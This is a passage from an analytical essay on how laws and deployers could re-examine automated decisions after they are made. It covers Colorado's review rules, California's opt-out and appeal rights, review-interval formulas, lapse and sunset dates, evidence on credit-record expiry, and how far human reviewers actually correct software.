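The law helps deployers discover faults by requiring developers to notify them of updates that are likely to affect a system's results. Suppose a letting agent uses software to set tenants' deposits, and the developer announces that a new version no longer counts eviction cases that a court dismissed. The agent has good reason to think that some current tenants paid too much. It must keep records for at least three years after each decision, and these may include the software version. It could therefore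 probably identify those tenants and refund the difference, but the law does not require it to look for them.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. Existing staff can help, but the department is unlikely to check the quality of many reviews.

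### What counts as a reasonable review in Colorado

The attorney general must issue rules clarifying the review right by 1 January 2027. The first draft came out on 11 August 2026, and the public could comment until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. An interim draft came out on 6 October.

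In the August draft, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) places the burden on the deployer to show that a review would not be commercially reasonable. The factors include the cost of the review, the deployer's size, the harm to the person and the reversibility of the outcome. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. A deployer can still refuse a review if it proves that the review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome.

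That last exception could defeat the presumption when people most need it. If a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease and quickly lets the flat to someone else, the landlord can argue that a review would come too late to change anything. The draft addresses this by requiring the deployer to pause the outcome during the review "where possible". A review could take up to 45 days, so the landlord might have to let the tenant stay that long.

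The draft also requires the reviewer to choose a type of review that could change the outcome. In one example, software counts rental violations against a tenant, but its data omits an investigation that cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again would produce the same answer, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In a second example, the tenant has a spotless record, which suggests the software malfunctioned. The reviewer should then examine the software, and the company can correct it and repeat the decision.

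A third example allows a much weaker review. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card because their credit score is too low. The review can end once the reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the score was below the threshold, without anyone looking at the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence if it is available.

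The August draft's rule on human review requires a deployer that finds a malfunction to reconsider the case of the person who asked for the review. It doesn't require the deployer to do the same for other people affected by the same fault. If one tenant's review showed a landlord that the software had misjudged 200 others, the landlord could wait for each of them to complain before reconsidering their cases.

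### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Businesses objected that they would have too little time to comply. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, warned that companies might have two months or less after the rules were settled to find qualified reviewers, train them and give them access to primary evidence. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months. The attorney general's department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw pointed out that this does not bind future enforcement. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the October hearing also complained about possible conflicts with existing laws.

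The sides also disagree about when software has influenced a decision enough for the law to apply. Under the October draft, the attorney general presumes influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter may agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons. That is true, but the draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, which the company can much more easily record.

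SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, argues that the law should not cover software merely because it picks out accounts, applications or transactions for a person to review. Such sorting is often harmless, but Michigan's fraud cases showed that the people involved do not always correct the software's errors.

Crenshaw also describes the October draft as more prescriptive than the statute, which according to the Chamber's letter requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. But the legal definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the output's main limitations and not default to it. Some parts of the August draft did go further than the statute. For example, it banned any use of automated decision-making technology to assist the review, though a reviewer with 200 pages of bank statements to check might reasonably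 want software to help.

In July the technology association CCIA (2026) warned that review rights for routine decisions would leave companies with less time for people who had lost a job or been turned down for one. The statute already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, which partly answers this concern. Few people use such rights in American health insurance, so the number of requests may also be small. If 1% of 10,000 rejected applicants asked for a review, a lender would have 100 cases to consider.

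Consumer groups are more worried about evasion. In July EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in asking the attorney general to close loopholes in the statute. By October the three groups considered the draft rules a positive step, but EPIC reports that its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. One remaining gap is the exclusion for fraud prevention, even though a false accusation of fraud can do far more damage than the refusal of a store card. Rules alone may not be able to close this gap, because legislators wrote the exclusion into the statute.

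### Opting out or appealing in California

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but cover fewer systems. They apply to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. A system is exempt if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

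A covered business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Opting out gives a job applicant a different process from the start, but no later review if that process goes wrong. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

People can also ask how a business will use an output in future decisions. This could be useful to someone under a continuing measure, who might learn that an old score will count against them if they apply again.

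Businesses must assess the risks of their automated systems and review the assessment at least every three years, or sooner after a material change. Like the EU's evaluation every two years, this review could reveal a fault without leading to any correction for the people already harmed.

A separate California bill, SB 947, covers the use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. The version introduced in 2026 relied mainly on a human check of the original decision as its safeguard.

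### Government agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires most federal departments to rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale before using it. The scale runs from effects that are reversible and brief to effects that are irreversible and perpetual. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also monitor each system's results on a schedule and tell people how to challenge a decision.

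The Canadian scale relies on facts that would also help decide which cases need a later review, but it uses them mainly to set safeguards for the original decision. This is sensible when an effect is irreversible, but less suitable when a decision lasts for years and remains easy to change, such as placement on a watch list.

A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires American federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI systems for harmful effects and to stop using a system that does not meet the minimum standards. Where appropriate, agencies must also give people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Like the EU's AI Act, the memorandum does not require agencies to re-examine decisions that a faulty system has already made.

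### The laws compared

| Law or policy | Review of the system | Review on request | Re-examination without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Impact assessment, with a further review when risks change | Yes, for decisions that software makes alone | No, but companies must correct inaccurate data |
| UK rules | Impact assessment, as under the GDPR | Yes, for decisions without meaningful human involvement | No, but companies must correct inaccurate data |
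| EU AI Act | Monitoring and correction of high-risk systems | Explanation only | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Evaluation at least every two years | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | Arguably, once a platform knows that a decision infringed someone's rights |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No regular review, but developers must announce material updates | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No |
| California's regulations | Risk assessment, with a review at least every three years | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out or an exception applies | No |
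| Canada's Directive | Scheduled monitoring | Through existing ways to challenge a decision | No |
| US federal memorandum | Ongoing monitoring | Yes, where appropriate | No |

### A re-examination rule for credit cards

Since 2010, American credit card companies have had to review an account at least every six months after raising its interest rate because of the cardholder's credit risk or market conditions. They must do this even if the cardholder does not ask. The company can consider either the factors behind the increase or those it currently uses to set rates for similar new accounts. If they justify a lower rate, it must apply that rate within 45 days. The reviews continue until the rate is no higher than it was before the increase.

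Suppose a company raises a woman's rate from 18% to 26% in January because she has missed payments, and she then pays on time. The company must reevaluate her account by July, and it might reduce the rate to 22%. If it finds she is still a poor risk, it can keep the rate at 26%, but it must check again within six months.

The company doesn't have to admit that the original increase was wrong, and it already has much of the evidence it needs, including her payments since January. A platform reviewing a banned driver would have no such recent record. The credit card rule also covers only rate increases, so a company that closes someone's account has no similar duty to reconsider.

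## Which decisions should be re-examined, and how often

The credit card rule works because a higher interest rate lasts for months, the company can lower it at any time, and the cardholder's payments since the increase provide new evidence. Many automated decisions lack at least one of these features. Reviewing a refused job application every six months would be pointless once someone else has the job, and a review six months after a deportation may come too late.

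### Six questions

A deployer has four main ways to catch a wrong decision that nobody challenges. It can check the decision before taking a step it can't undo. It can review the decision at set intervals. It can re-examine it after a trigger, such as new evidence or a newly discovered fault in the model. Or it can let the decision lapse on a fixed date unless someone has a good reason to renew it. Six questions help a deployer choose among them.

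| Question | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| How long does the effect last? | Periodic review and lapse are useful only for effects that continue |
| Can it be undone? | If not, the check has to come first |
| Will relevant facts or evidence change? | Slow changes call for periodic review, while a change that the deployer can detect should be a trigger |
| Would the person notice an error and be able to appeal? | If not, the deployer has to start the review |
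| Could the same fault affect many people? | If so, one confirmed error should trigger a search for the others |
| Who has relied on the outcome? | The reviewer may have to hear from other people, or leave past effects alone |

A deployer should consider each answer separately, because decisions with the same total score can need different responses. A deportation order and a fraud flag might score the same, although the first mainly needs a check beforehand and the second needs reviews while it lasts. Many decisions need more than one response. For the driver's ban, the platform should suspend her account before closing it, review the closure periodically, and rescore her as soon as it finds a fault in the old model.

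The third question covers evidence as well as facts. In the driver's case, camera footage may still turn up. If neither the facts nor the evidence can change, a later review is useful only when the first was careless or, as with many automated decisions, never happened.

Applied to five kinds of decision, the questions lead to roughly these responses:

| Decision | Check first | Periodic review | Trigger | Lapse |
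|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Before a suspension becomes permanent | Yes | New evidence, a faulty model or a retired rule | For less serious violations |
| Benefit-fraud flag | Before payments stop | While the flag remains | A fault in the data or the matching rule | Yes |
| Refused job application | Before someone else gets the job | No | A fault found while the job is still open | For any score the employer keeps |
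| Refused treatment | Before an urgent refusal takes effect | If the treatment could still help later | A change in the patient's condition | No |
| Deportation order | Immediately before removal | While the order is waiting | New danger in the destination country | Rarely |

Each of these cases has a difficult side.

### A ban that protects someone else

In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after its owner posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, upheld the ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta's staff had acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

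The first three questions all favour reviewing this ban, because it is permanent, Meta can easily lift it, and the man may change. But the journalist relies on it for her safety. She told the Board that he had also stalked her offline, and that she had taken security measures that restricted her life. A yearly review meant to be fair to him would burden her, because Meta would have to ask her about him each time or risk missing that he was still following her.

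Meta could reduce that burden by reviewing such bans less often and requiring strong evidence before lifting one. But anyone it had wrongly accused of something equally serious would then wait just as long. The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said Meta had banned them over child sexual exploitation material they never posted. The Board did not decide whether they were right. Such a grave accusation makes caution more reasonable, but it also makes a mistake worse. Long gaps between reviews are easier to defend if someone has first examined the accusation thoroughly.

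Most violations of Meta's rules earn a strike that expires after a year, but an account that collects enough strikes is permanently banned. For a user near the limit, one more strike can make the difference between a clean record a year later and a lifetime ban. The Oversight Board suggested that even for a very serious violation, a long but temporary suspension may be more proportionate than a permanent ban if there are mitigating factors.

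YouTube has moved some way towards lapse with a pilot programme that lets some banned creators request a new channel after one year. YouTube can refuse, and creators don't get their old channel or subscribers back. Creators can also appeal a ban during its first year, and YouTube judges these appeals by its current rules. But if YouTube drops a rule in the third year of a ban, a creator banned under that rule is too late to appeal. A trigger would suit this case well, since a platform knows when it has dropped a rule and could search its records for the people banned under it.

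### Child Benefit and travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. In 2025 it used travel data to look for claimants who had left the country for more than eight weeks, which normally ends their entitlement. It suspended 23,794 claims in the first rollout. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of those claimants were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. A pilot in 2024 had gone well, but the full version dropped an early check of payroll data, according to *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026). That check could have shown that many of these parents were working in Britain.

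A parent soon notices a missing payment, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. HMRC later apologised to those it found eligible and backdated their money. The decision was therefore visible, open to challenge and largely reversible. Under the fifth question, however, it needed more protection than those features might suggest, because one missing check affected thousands of families at once. If HMRC had suspended 100 claims at random and finished investigating them before going further, it would probably have found that between 49 and 69 were eligible, which would have been enough to stop the rollout.

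Checking before stopping payments costs money, because the agency keeps paying people who really have left while it checks. HMRC estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million and that the programme returned £14 for every £1 spent, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026); the government usually expects at least £3. An agency can stop the payments of more eligible families than ineligible ones and still report an excellent return. In this case, a cheap payroll check would have avoided much of the conflict. If the only reliable check took two months, the agency would have to choose between paying some people who weren't entitled and leaving some families short of money. The test favours paying, because the agency can better bear the loss.

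### Jobs, treatment and deportation

Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects a nurse, and the employer finds the fault after hiring someone else. The new nurse left her old job for this one, so dismissing her would harm someone who did nothing wrong. The employer can examine a sample of past rejections, which would also help with the problem of selective labels, but this mainly benefits future applicants and offers the rejected nurse almost nothing. If the employer identified her as one of the people affected, it could offer her an interview for the next vacancy. If it keeps her low score and uses it to screen her later applications, the refusal has become a continuing decision, and the score should lapse.

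Some medical refusals need review much sooner than others. If an insurer's software refuses a drug that works only when the patient starts it within three weeks, a yearly review comes too late, and the patient may be too ill to appeal. A clinician should check the refusal before it takes effect. For a disease that progresses slowly, the insurer can review the refusal whenever a new scan arrives. But checking every urgent refusal takes clinicians' time and may lengthen the queue for everyone. The insurer could shorten the queue by letting software approve requests but never refuse them, though it would then pay for some treatments that don't help.

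A government may wait years before carrying out a deportation order, and in that time a war may start in the destination country or the person may have children. An official should therefore check the order again just before removal. This check gives people a reason to delay their removal, since each extra year can create new facts in their favour. Ignoring those facts would remove the incentive, but the government might then send someone into a war that began after the judge's decision.

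The second question can also mislead deployers who treat it as a test of whether a review is worthwhile. A government could then avoid reviews by deporting people quickly, because deportation is hard to reverse. Officials should check a decision earlier when it is hard to undo, but still reconsider it afterwards if new evidence suggests it was wrong.

### Setting the interval

Engineers have long faced a similar problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a backup generator. Testing it every day is expensive, but if nobody tests it for years, it may not work when the power goes out. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model, by Barlow and colleagues, in which each inspection has a cost and so does each unit of time that a failure goes undetected. The best schedule has the lowest expected total cost.

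The same model can set the interval for reviewing a continuing decision. Suppose that

- a review costs *c*;
- a correct decision becomes wrong at a rate of *λ* a year;
- each year under a wrong decision does harm *h*; and
- the deployer reviews the decision every *T* years.

Reviews then cost *c*/*T* a year. In each interval, the chance that the decision becomes wrong is about *λT*, as long as *λT* is small. An error is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it, or *T*/2 years, before the next review. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average for undetected failures in machines. The expected harm in one interval is therefore *λT* × *hT*/2. Dividing by *T* gives the harm per year, and the total yearly cost is

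*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when *c*/*T*² = *λh*/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*λh*).

Suppose a review of a banned driver's case costs £60, 5% of justified bans become unnecessary each year, and an unnecessary ban costs a part-time driver £3,000 a year. Then *T* = √(120/150) = 0.89 years, or about 11 months.

| Interval | Reviews, per year | Harm from errors, per year | Total |
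|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £240 | £19 | £259 |
| 6 months | £120 | £38 | £158 |
| 11 months | £67 | £67 | £134 |
| 1 year | £60 | £75 | £135 |
| 2 years | £30 | £150 | £180 |

Reviewing every 11 months and reviewing every year differ in cost by about £1, so a deployer can choose a convenient date. It doesn't need very good estimates either. If only 1.25% of bans became unnecessary each year, the best interval would be twice as long, but keeping to 11 months would cost only 25% more than the minimum. This helps because a platform has little evidence about how banned drivers would behave if it let them back. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also provides a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown.

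Because of the square root, quadrupling the harm halves the interval. The interval also depends heavily on whose harm counts. In the earlier example of a wrongful suspension, the driver bore 95% of the loss and the platform 5%. A platform that counted only its own 5% would set *h* at £150 and review the ban every four years. Even if it did the calculation correctly, it could leave drivers under unnecessary bans for far too long.

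The rate at which decisions become wrong may also change over time. In Kaio and Osaki's approximation, the frequency of inspections is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If bans are four times as likely to become unnecessary in their first year as in later years, the platform should review them twice as often in the first year.

A shared rule usually needs checking more often than one person's file. Suppose checking the rule costs £6,000, 100 times as much as checking one file, but the rule governs 1,000 continuing decisions. If the rule has a 5% chance each year of becoming wrong for all of them, the harm is 1,000 times as great as for one file, and the best interval between checks falls to about three and a half months.

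### Reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that every review catches every error. If each review independently has only a 50% chance of catching one, an error survives the first review half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. On average it survives one review, which adds a full interval to the original half. The error then lasts 1.5*T* instead of 0.5*T*, and the best interval becomes

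*T* = √(*c*/1.5*λh*) = √(60/225) = 0.52 years,

or about six months. A formula in Kaio and Osaki's paper for inspections that miss some failures gives the same result.

Reviewing more often only partly makes up for reviews that miss errors. Even at the best interval, the yearly cost rises from £134 to £232. A review that caught every error would be equally good value at £180, three times the cost. A deployer choosing between two quick reviews a year and one thorough review should therefore find out how many more errors the thorough one would catch.

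More reviews help only if each one has a new chance of finding errors that earlier reviews missed. Suppose the reviewer always catches half of the errors and always misses the other half, perhaps because only camera recordings would reveal them and the reviewer never asks for recordings. Reviewing the file every six months would not help the people affected by the errors the reviewer misses. The best interval gets longer, at about 15 months, because each review has only half as many errors to find. The deployer should use different evidence or a different kind of reviewer rather than review more often. A second language model may not be enough, since models tend to make the same errors.

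A deployer can check which situation it is in by giving the same 200 files to a second team that gathers its own evidence. If the second team finds errors that the first team misses every time, the first team needs a new method.

### What the formula leaves out

The inspection model assumes that the machine works at the start. Kaio and Osaki show that when inspections are unreliable, the first interval should be longer than the later ones, because a machine that has passed an unreliable inspection may already have failed. But an automated decision may be wrong from its first day, as most of the Michigan agency's fraud findings seem to have been. If nobody has checked the decision, it makes more sense for the first interval to be shorter than the later ones. If 10% of bans are wrong from the outset, each month's delay before the first review costs an average of £25 per ban. A £60 review that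 catches these errors pays for itself if they would otherwise have lasted about two and a half months.

The most serious omission is that a review can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Suppose each review has a 2% chance of wrongly lifting a justified ban, and that doing so costs £5,000. This adds an expected cost of about £100 to the £60 for each review, and the best interval grows from 11 months to about a year and a half. With a 10% chance, it grows to nearly three years. Likewise, the main argument for long gaps between parole hearings is the fear of releasing someone dangerous.

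Wrongly reversing a benefits award takes money from someone entitled to it. An agency that counts only its staff costs and the overpayments it prevents will review people too often, because it ignores the eligible people who lose their benefits over a missing form.

The formula also treats every year of harm alike. But a driver might live on savings for two months, then fall behind on the rent and lose her home. If harm rises sharply after a certain point, the review should come before that point, even if the average harm would justify a later date. A fixed schedule also doesn't account for new information. If the platform learns in February that its model misread location data, it shouldn't wait for the reviews due in December.

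### Letting a decision lapse

A deployer that can't review decisions well may do better to let them expire automatically, as legislatures do when they give laws sunset clauses. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if nobody acts. A legislature can always repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, but both take effort, so the default matters a great deal. An early American example is the US Constitution's two-year limit on military funding, which Alexander Hamilton defended because it would make Congress debate at least every two years whether to keep an army.

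Gersen argues that temporary laws have an advantage when the first decision is likely to be wrong and better information will come later. When the first decision is likely to be right, renewing it mostly wastes effort and gives opponents another chance to end a good policy.

To apply this argument to bans, suppose that keeping a justified ban prevents £1,000 of loss a year, while keeping an unjustified one costs £3,000. Without a review, the platform can't tell which bans are justified, so it should keep them only while more than 75% are. If 5% of the justified bans become unnecessary each year, how long that share takes to fall to 75% depends on how high it was at the start.

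| Bans justified at the start | When they should lapse |
|---|---|
| 100% | After about 5 years and 9 months |
| 90% | After about 3 years and 8 months |
| 80% | After about 1 year and 4 months |
| 70% | The platform should not have imposed them without further checks |

A platform with weak evidence should choose short bans. But Gersen warns that legislators may give little thought to a law because it is temporary, and a platform might likewise ban people on weaker evidence because the ban lasts only six months. Someone who relies on the platform for her income can lose a great deal in that time.

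Expiry also has to be a real possibility. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations that legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes how reviews of American state agencies became routine once the agencies learned to survive them. It also summarises a study that links sunset laws with a 27% rise in economic output per person within ten years. That estimate is hard to believe, and it falls considerably when states that lack a good comparison are excluded. The account of routine reviews is more plausible. If a platform's software automatically renewed every expiring ban, the bans would in effect be permanent.

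### What happens when old credit records disappear

Credit reports provide the best evidence about lapse for individuals, because the law requires credit bureaus to remove negative information after a fixed period, whether or not the person has changed. American bureaus must remove bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative items after seven. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) reports that comparable records generally stay on credit reports for three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and fifteen in Brazil.

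*What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) followed tens of thousands of Americans with an old bankruptcy on their credit reports. The bankruptcy flag was still lowering the scores and credit limits of the people who had recovered best when it was removed in the tenth year. After its removal, those who already had the best scores in the group overtook an average of 19% of the general population, and higher scorers' credit card limits rose by about $1,800 more than the normal trend. People with low scores gained little because they had other problems on their reports.

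Musto found that the gains did not last. By September 1997, people whose bankruptcy flags had been removed by early 1996 had lower scores than people without bankruptcies who had started with the same scores. They also owed about $8,200 more than their earlier borrowing and scores predicted, and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concluded that hiding the bankruptcies had led lenders to extend them too much credit.

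To better isolate the effect of the flag, Dobbie and colleagues compared former bankrupts with one another. The bureaus remove flags after seven years for Chapter 13 bankruptcies and after ten for Chapter 7, so the researchers could compare people who lost their flags after seven years with people who still had theirs. Three years after removal, credit card limits were $1,328 higher, compared with an average of $2,784 beforehand. The researchers found no sign of the later harm that Musto reported, although three years may be too short to see all of it. Musto compared former bankrupts with people who had never gone bankrupt, so some of the decline could reflect differences between these groups that their scores did not capture.

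Losing the flag did almost nothing for people's jobs. In tax records covering 3.5 million people, Dobbie and colleagues could rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points. They also examined whether a recently removed flag, which new lenders and employers could no longer see, would still have predicted anything useful:

| Outcome over the next three years | People with no bankruptcy | Difference for people with a hidden flag |
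|---|---|---|
| Falls behind on a credit card | 19.3% | 5.2 points higher |
| Falls behind on a mortgage | 11.7% | 11.1 points higher |
| Is still in the same job | 35.2% | At most 0.9 points either way |

In these comparisons, which account for people's earlier credit scores or, for jobs, their starting wage and industry, an old bankruptcy was still useful to a mortgage lender after seven or more years but practically useless to an employer. A single expiry date will be too early for some users of the record and too late for others. In the driver's case, a delivery platform might have reason to consult the fraud flag for longer than a phone company should.

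The employment result may not apply to fraud flags. In Sweden, Bos, Breza and Liberman found that removing records of default raised employment by about three percentage points and earnings by about 7%. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a default is a much worse sign in Sweden because far fewer people there fall behind on their debts. A fraud flag is also rare, and it is more incriminating than a bankruptcy, so removing one could do more to help someone find work.

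When old bankruptcy flags disappear from credit records, lenders can no longer distinguish former bankrupts from safer borrowers, so the safer borrowers may pay slightly more. In car loans, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing the flags transfers about $19 million a year to former bankrupts and destroys about $598,000 of overall economic value, or about three cents for every dollar transferred. A later abstract of the paper reports that keeping the flags forever would cost former bankrupts a lot and make the market only modestly more efficient.

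These estimates concern true records. A false fraud flag misleads lenders, so removing it early helps both the person and the market. An expiry date alone leaves a false flag in place for as long as a true one. The driver's flag should therefore be reviewed well before its six years are up, and it should still expire in case the review never happens or misses the mistake.

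## How a deployer can build re-examination in

The platform in the invented example kept no list of who had read the driver's fraud flag, so a review date and an expiry date would not be enough to clear her name. A deployer has to prepare for later review at the time it makes the decision. A workable design has seven parts: a record of the decision, a provisional period, triggers for review, a re-run of old decisions on each corrected model, a random sample, a reviewer who can change the result, and a remedy that reaches everyone who received the original decision. Suppose the platform had built all seven before March 2024.

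### The decision record

On the night the software flags the driver, it also saves a record.

| Field | Entry for the driver |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Copies of the three refunds, her delivery times and her phone's location that week |
| Model | The version number and the threshold of 0.80 |
| Output | A score of 0.83 |
| Reason | Three refunds from one building within a week |
| Review date | March 2025 |
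| Recipients | None yet |

The platform has to copy the inputs because its live data will change. If a customer later admits that a parcel turned up, the refund may disappear from the driver's file, and nobody could then reproduce the 0.83. A deployer that rents a language model should also save the instructions it gives the model, since the provider can change the model without renaming it.

The reason a deployer gives for a decision has to be specific enough to dispute. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft rules, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A rejected applicant who hears only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer explains that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, the applicant can check the record and question the requirement.

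Deployers can easily forget to keep a list of recipients, which is hard to reconstruct later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes the same problem in software. A system can repair the consequences of a bad record only if it logged which actions relied on that record at the time it took them. Most of the surveyed systems kept no such log.

### A provisional period

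The platform suspends the driver for two weeks instead of closing her account. It sends nothing to the shared fraud database during the suspension, because it cannot make a bank disregard a flag it has already seen. A staff member asks the building's manager for the camera footage before the system overwrites it, and asks the driver where she left the parcels.

If the platform misses its own deadline, the account should reopen automatically. Otherwise the platform could prolong suspensions with almost no consequence to itself. A bank holding scam victims' savings would need an exception, but someone outside the fraud team should have to approve each extension.

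In this version of the case, the check fails. The building's manager doesn't reply, and the driver says she left the parcels in the lobby, which proves nothing either way. The platform closes her account and sends the flag, and the software adds the fraud database to the list of recipients.

### What sets off a review

Four things can now bring her case back:

- The review date arrives.
- New facts emerge, either from the driver or in the platform's own data.
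- The platform updates the model.
- Someone finds a fault in the model, the data or the rule.

The platform can look for many new facts itself. For example, its software could alert a reviewer if more parcels go missing in the same building while the driver is banned. She can't see that information, so a system that relied on her to report it would never receive it.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. A platform that retrains its model every night would generate many tiny changes in old scores, and reviewers would soon ignore them. It could instead rescore closed accounts whenever it releases a new version, and send a reviewer only the cases whose score crosses the threshold.

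### Running old decisions through a new model

In February 2025 the platform releases a retrained model and runs it on the saved inputs of every closed account. The driver's score falls from 0.83 to 0.41.

The two models may disagree because the old one misread phone locations in tall buildings, because the new one has a fault of its own, or for no important reason. In the college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, the two models used the same method and differed only in which years of applications they learned from, but their scores for the same applicant still differed by an average of 1.5 tenths of the ranking. They disagreed most often about applicants in the middle, where the decisions were hardest. Many changed results will therefore be close calls rather than clear mistakes.

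The platform can partly separate these explanations by training the new model ten times with different random seeds. If the driver's score always falls between 0.35 and 0.47, the drop is probably not due to random variation in training. If it ranges from 0.40 to 0.85, the new score is weak evidence. Even a stable score shows only that the new model rates the driver differently from the old one, so someone still has to find out what happened to the parcels.

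For a minor restriction, such as a ban on carrying expensive parcels, the platform could reasonably skip that step and rely on the new score. A mistake would do little harm, and a review might cost more than the restriction itself.

An unchanged score doesn't prove that a decision was right, because both models may make the same mistake. Suppose the platform rescores 9,000 closed accounts. The result changes for 600 of them, and 240 of those closures were wrong. If 5% of the other 8,400 closures were also wrong, the re-run misses 420 mistakes, almost two-thirds of the total. It is still an efficient place to start, since 40% of the cases it picks out are mistakes.

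### Re-examining cases at random

To estimate how many errors remain, the platform has to investigate some cases that nothing has drawn attention to. Suppose it closes 3,000 accounts a year and drivers challenge 300 of the closures. It picks 400 of the other 2,700 at random and investigates each thoroughly. If 40 turn out to be wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three percentage points, so probably between 190 and 350 of the 2,700 accounts were wrongly closed.

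The sample should include cases that staff have already checked. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food benefits in which staff checked the cases that AI flagged, and an ordinary review covered only the rest. This arrangement worked slightly better when the AI missed errors than when staff failed to correct errors in the cases it flagged, because nobody checked those cases again.

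The driver has only about a 15% chance of being in the sample. The sample mainly helps people like her indirectly, by showing whether the platform needs to investigate everyone.

### Whether human reviewers correct the software

All of this depends on reviewers changing wrong decisions, and recent experiments on whether they do have had mixed results. None of the experiments tested a scheduled review of an old decision, so the evidence is indirect.

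In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment.

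A larger experiment found similar deference in decisions more like the driver's. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), so the software's design mattered more than the person checking it.

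Some reviewers do resist, as the admissions officers did. Lee and colleagues also cite research on a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. It also reports research in which the better-performing judges seemed to use details from the case reports that the worse ones did not.

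The admissions officers had whole applications to read, and this access to other evidence may explain part of the difference. But the doctors could consult other sources too, so having evidence available is probably not enough. The reviewer should look at that evidence before seeing the software's answer.

Reviewers may also notice a mistake without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

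Figures like these also affect the random sample. If reviewers catch a share *s* of wrong decisions and wrongly object to a share *f* of correct ones, and they mark a share *r* of the sample as wrong, the true error rate *p* is

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

If a platform's reviewers had the *EduPanel* error rates and marked 20% of closures as wrong, the platform should conclude that about 29% were wrong. If they marked 10%, there might be no wrong closures, because false alarms alone would produce that figure. The platform therefore needs to measure its reviewers' error rates, using test cases whose correct answers it already knows.

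### Giving the reviewer a chance to disagree

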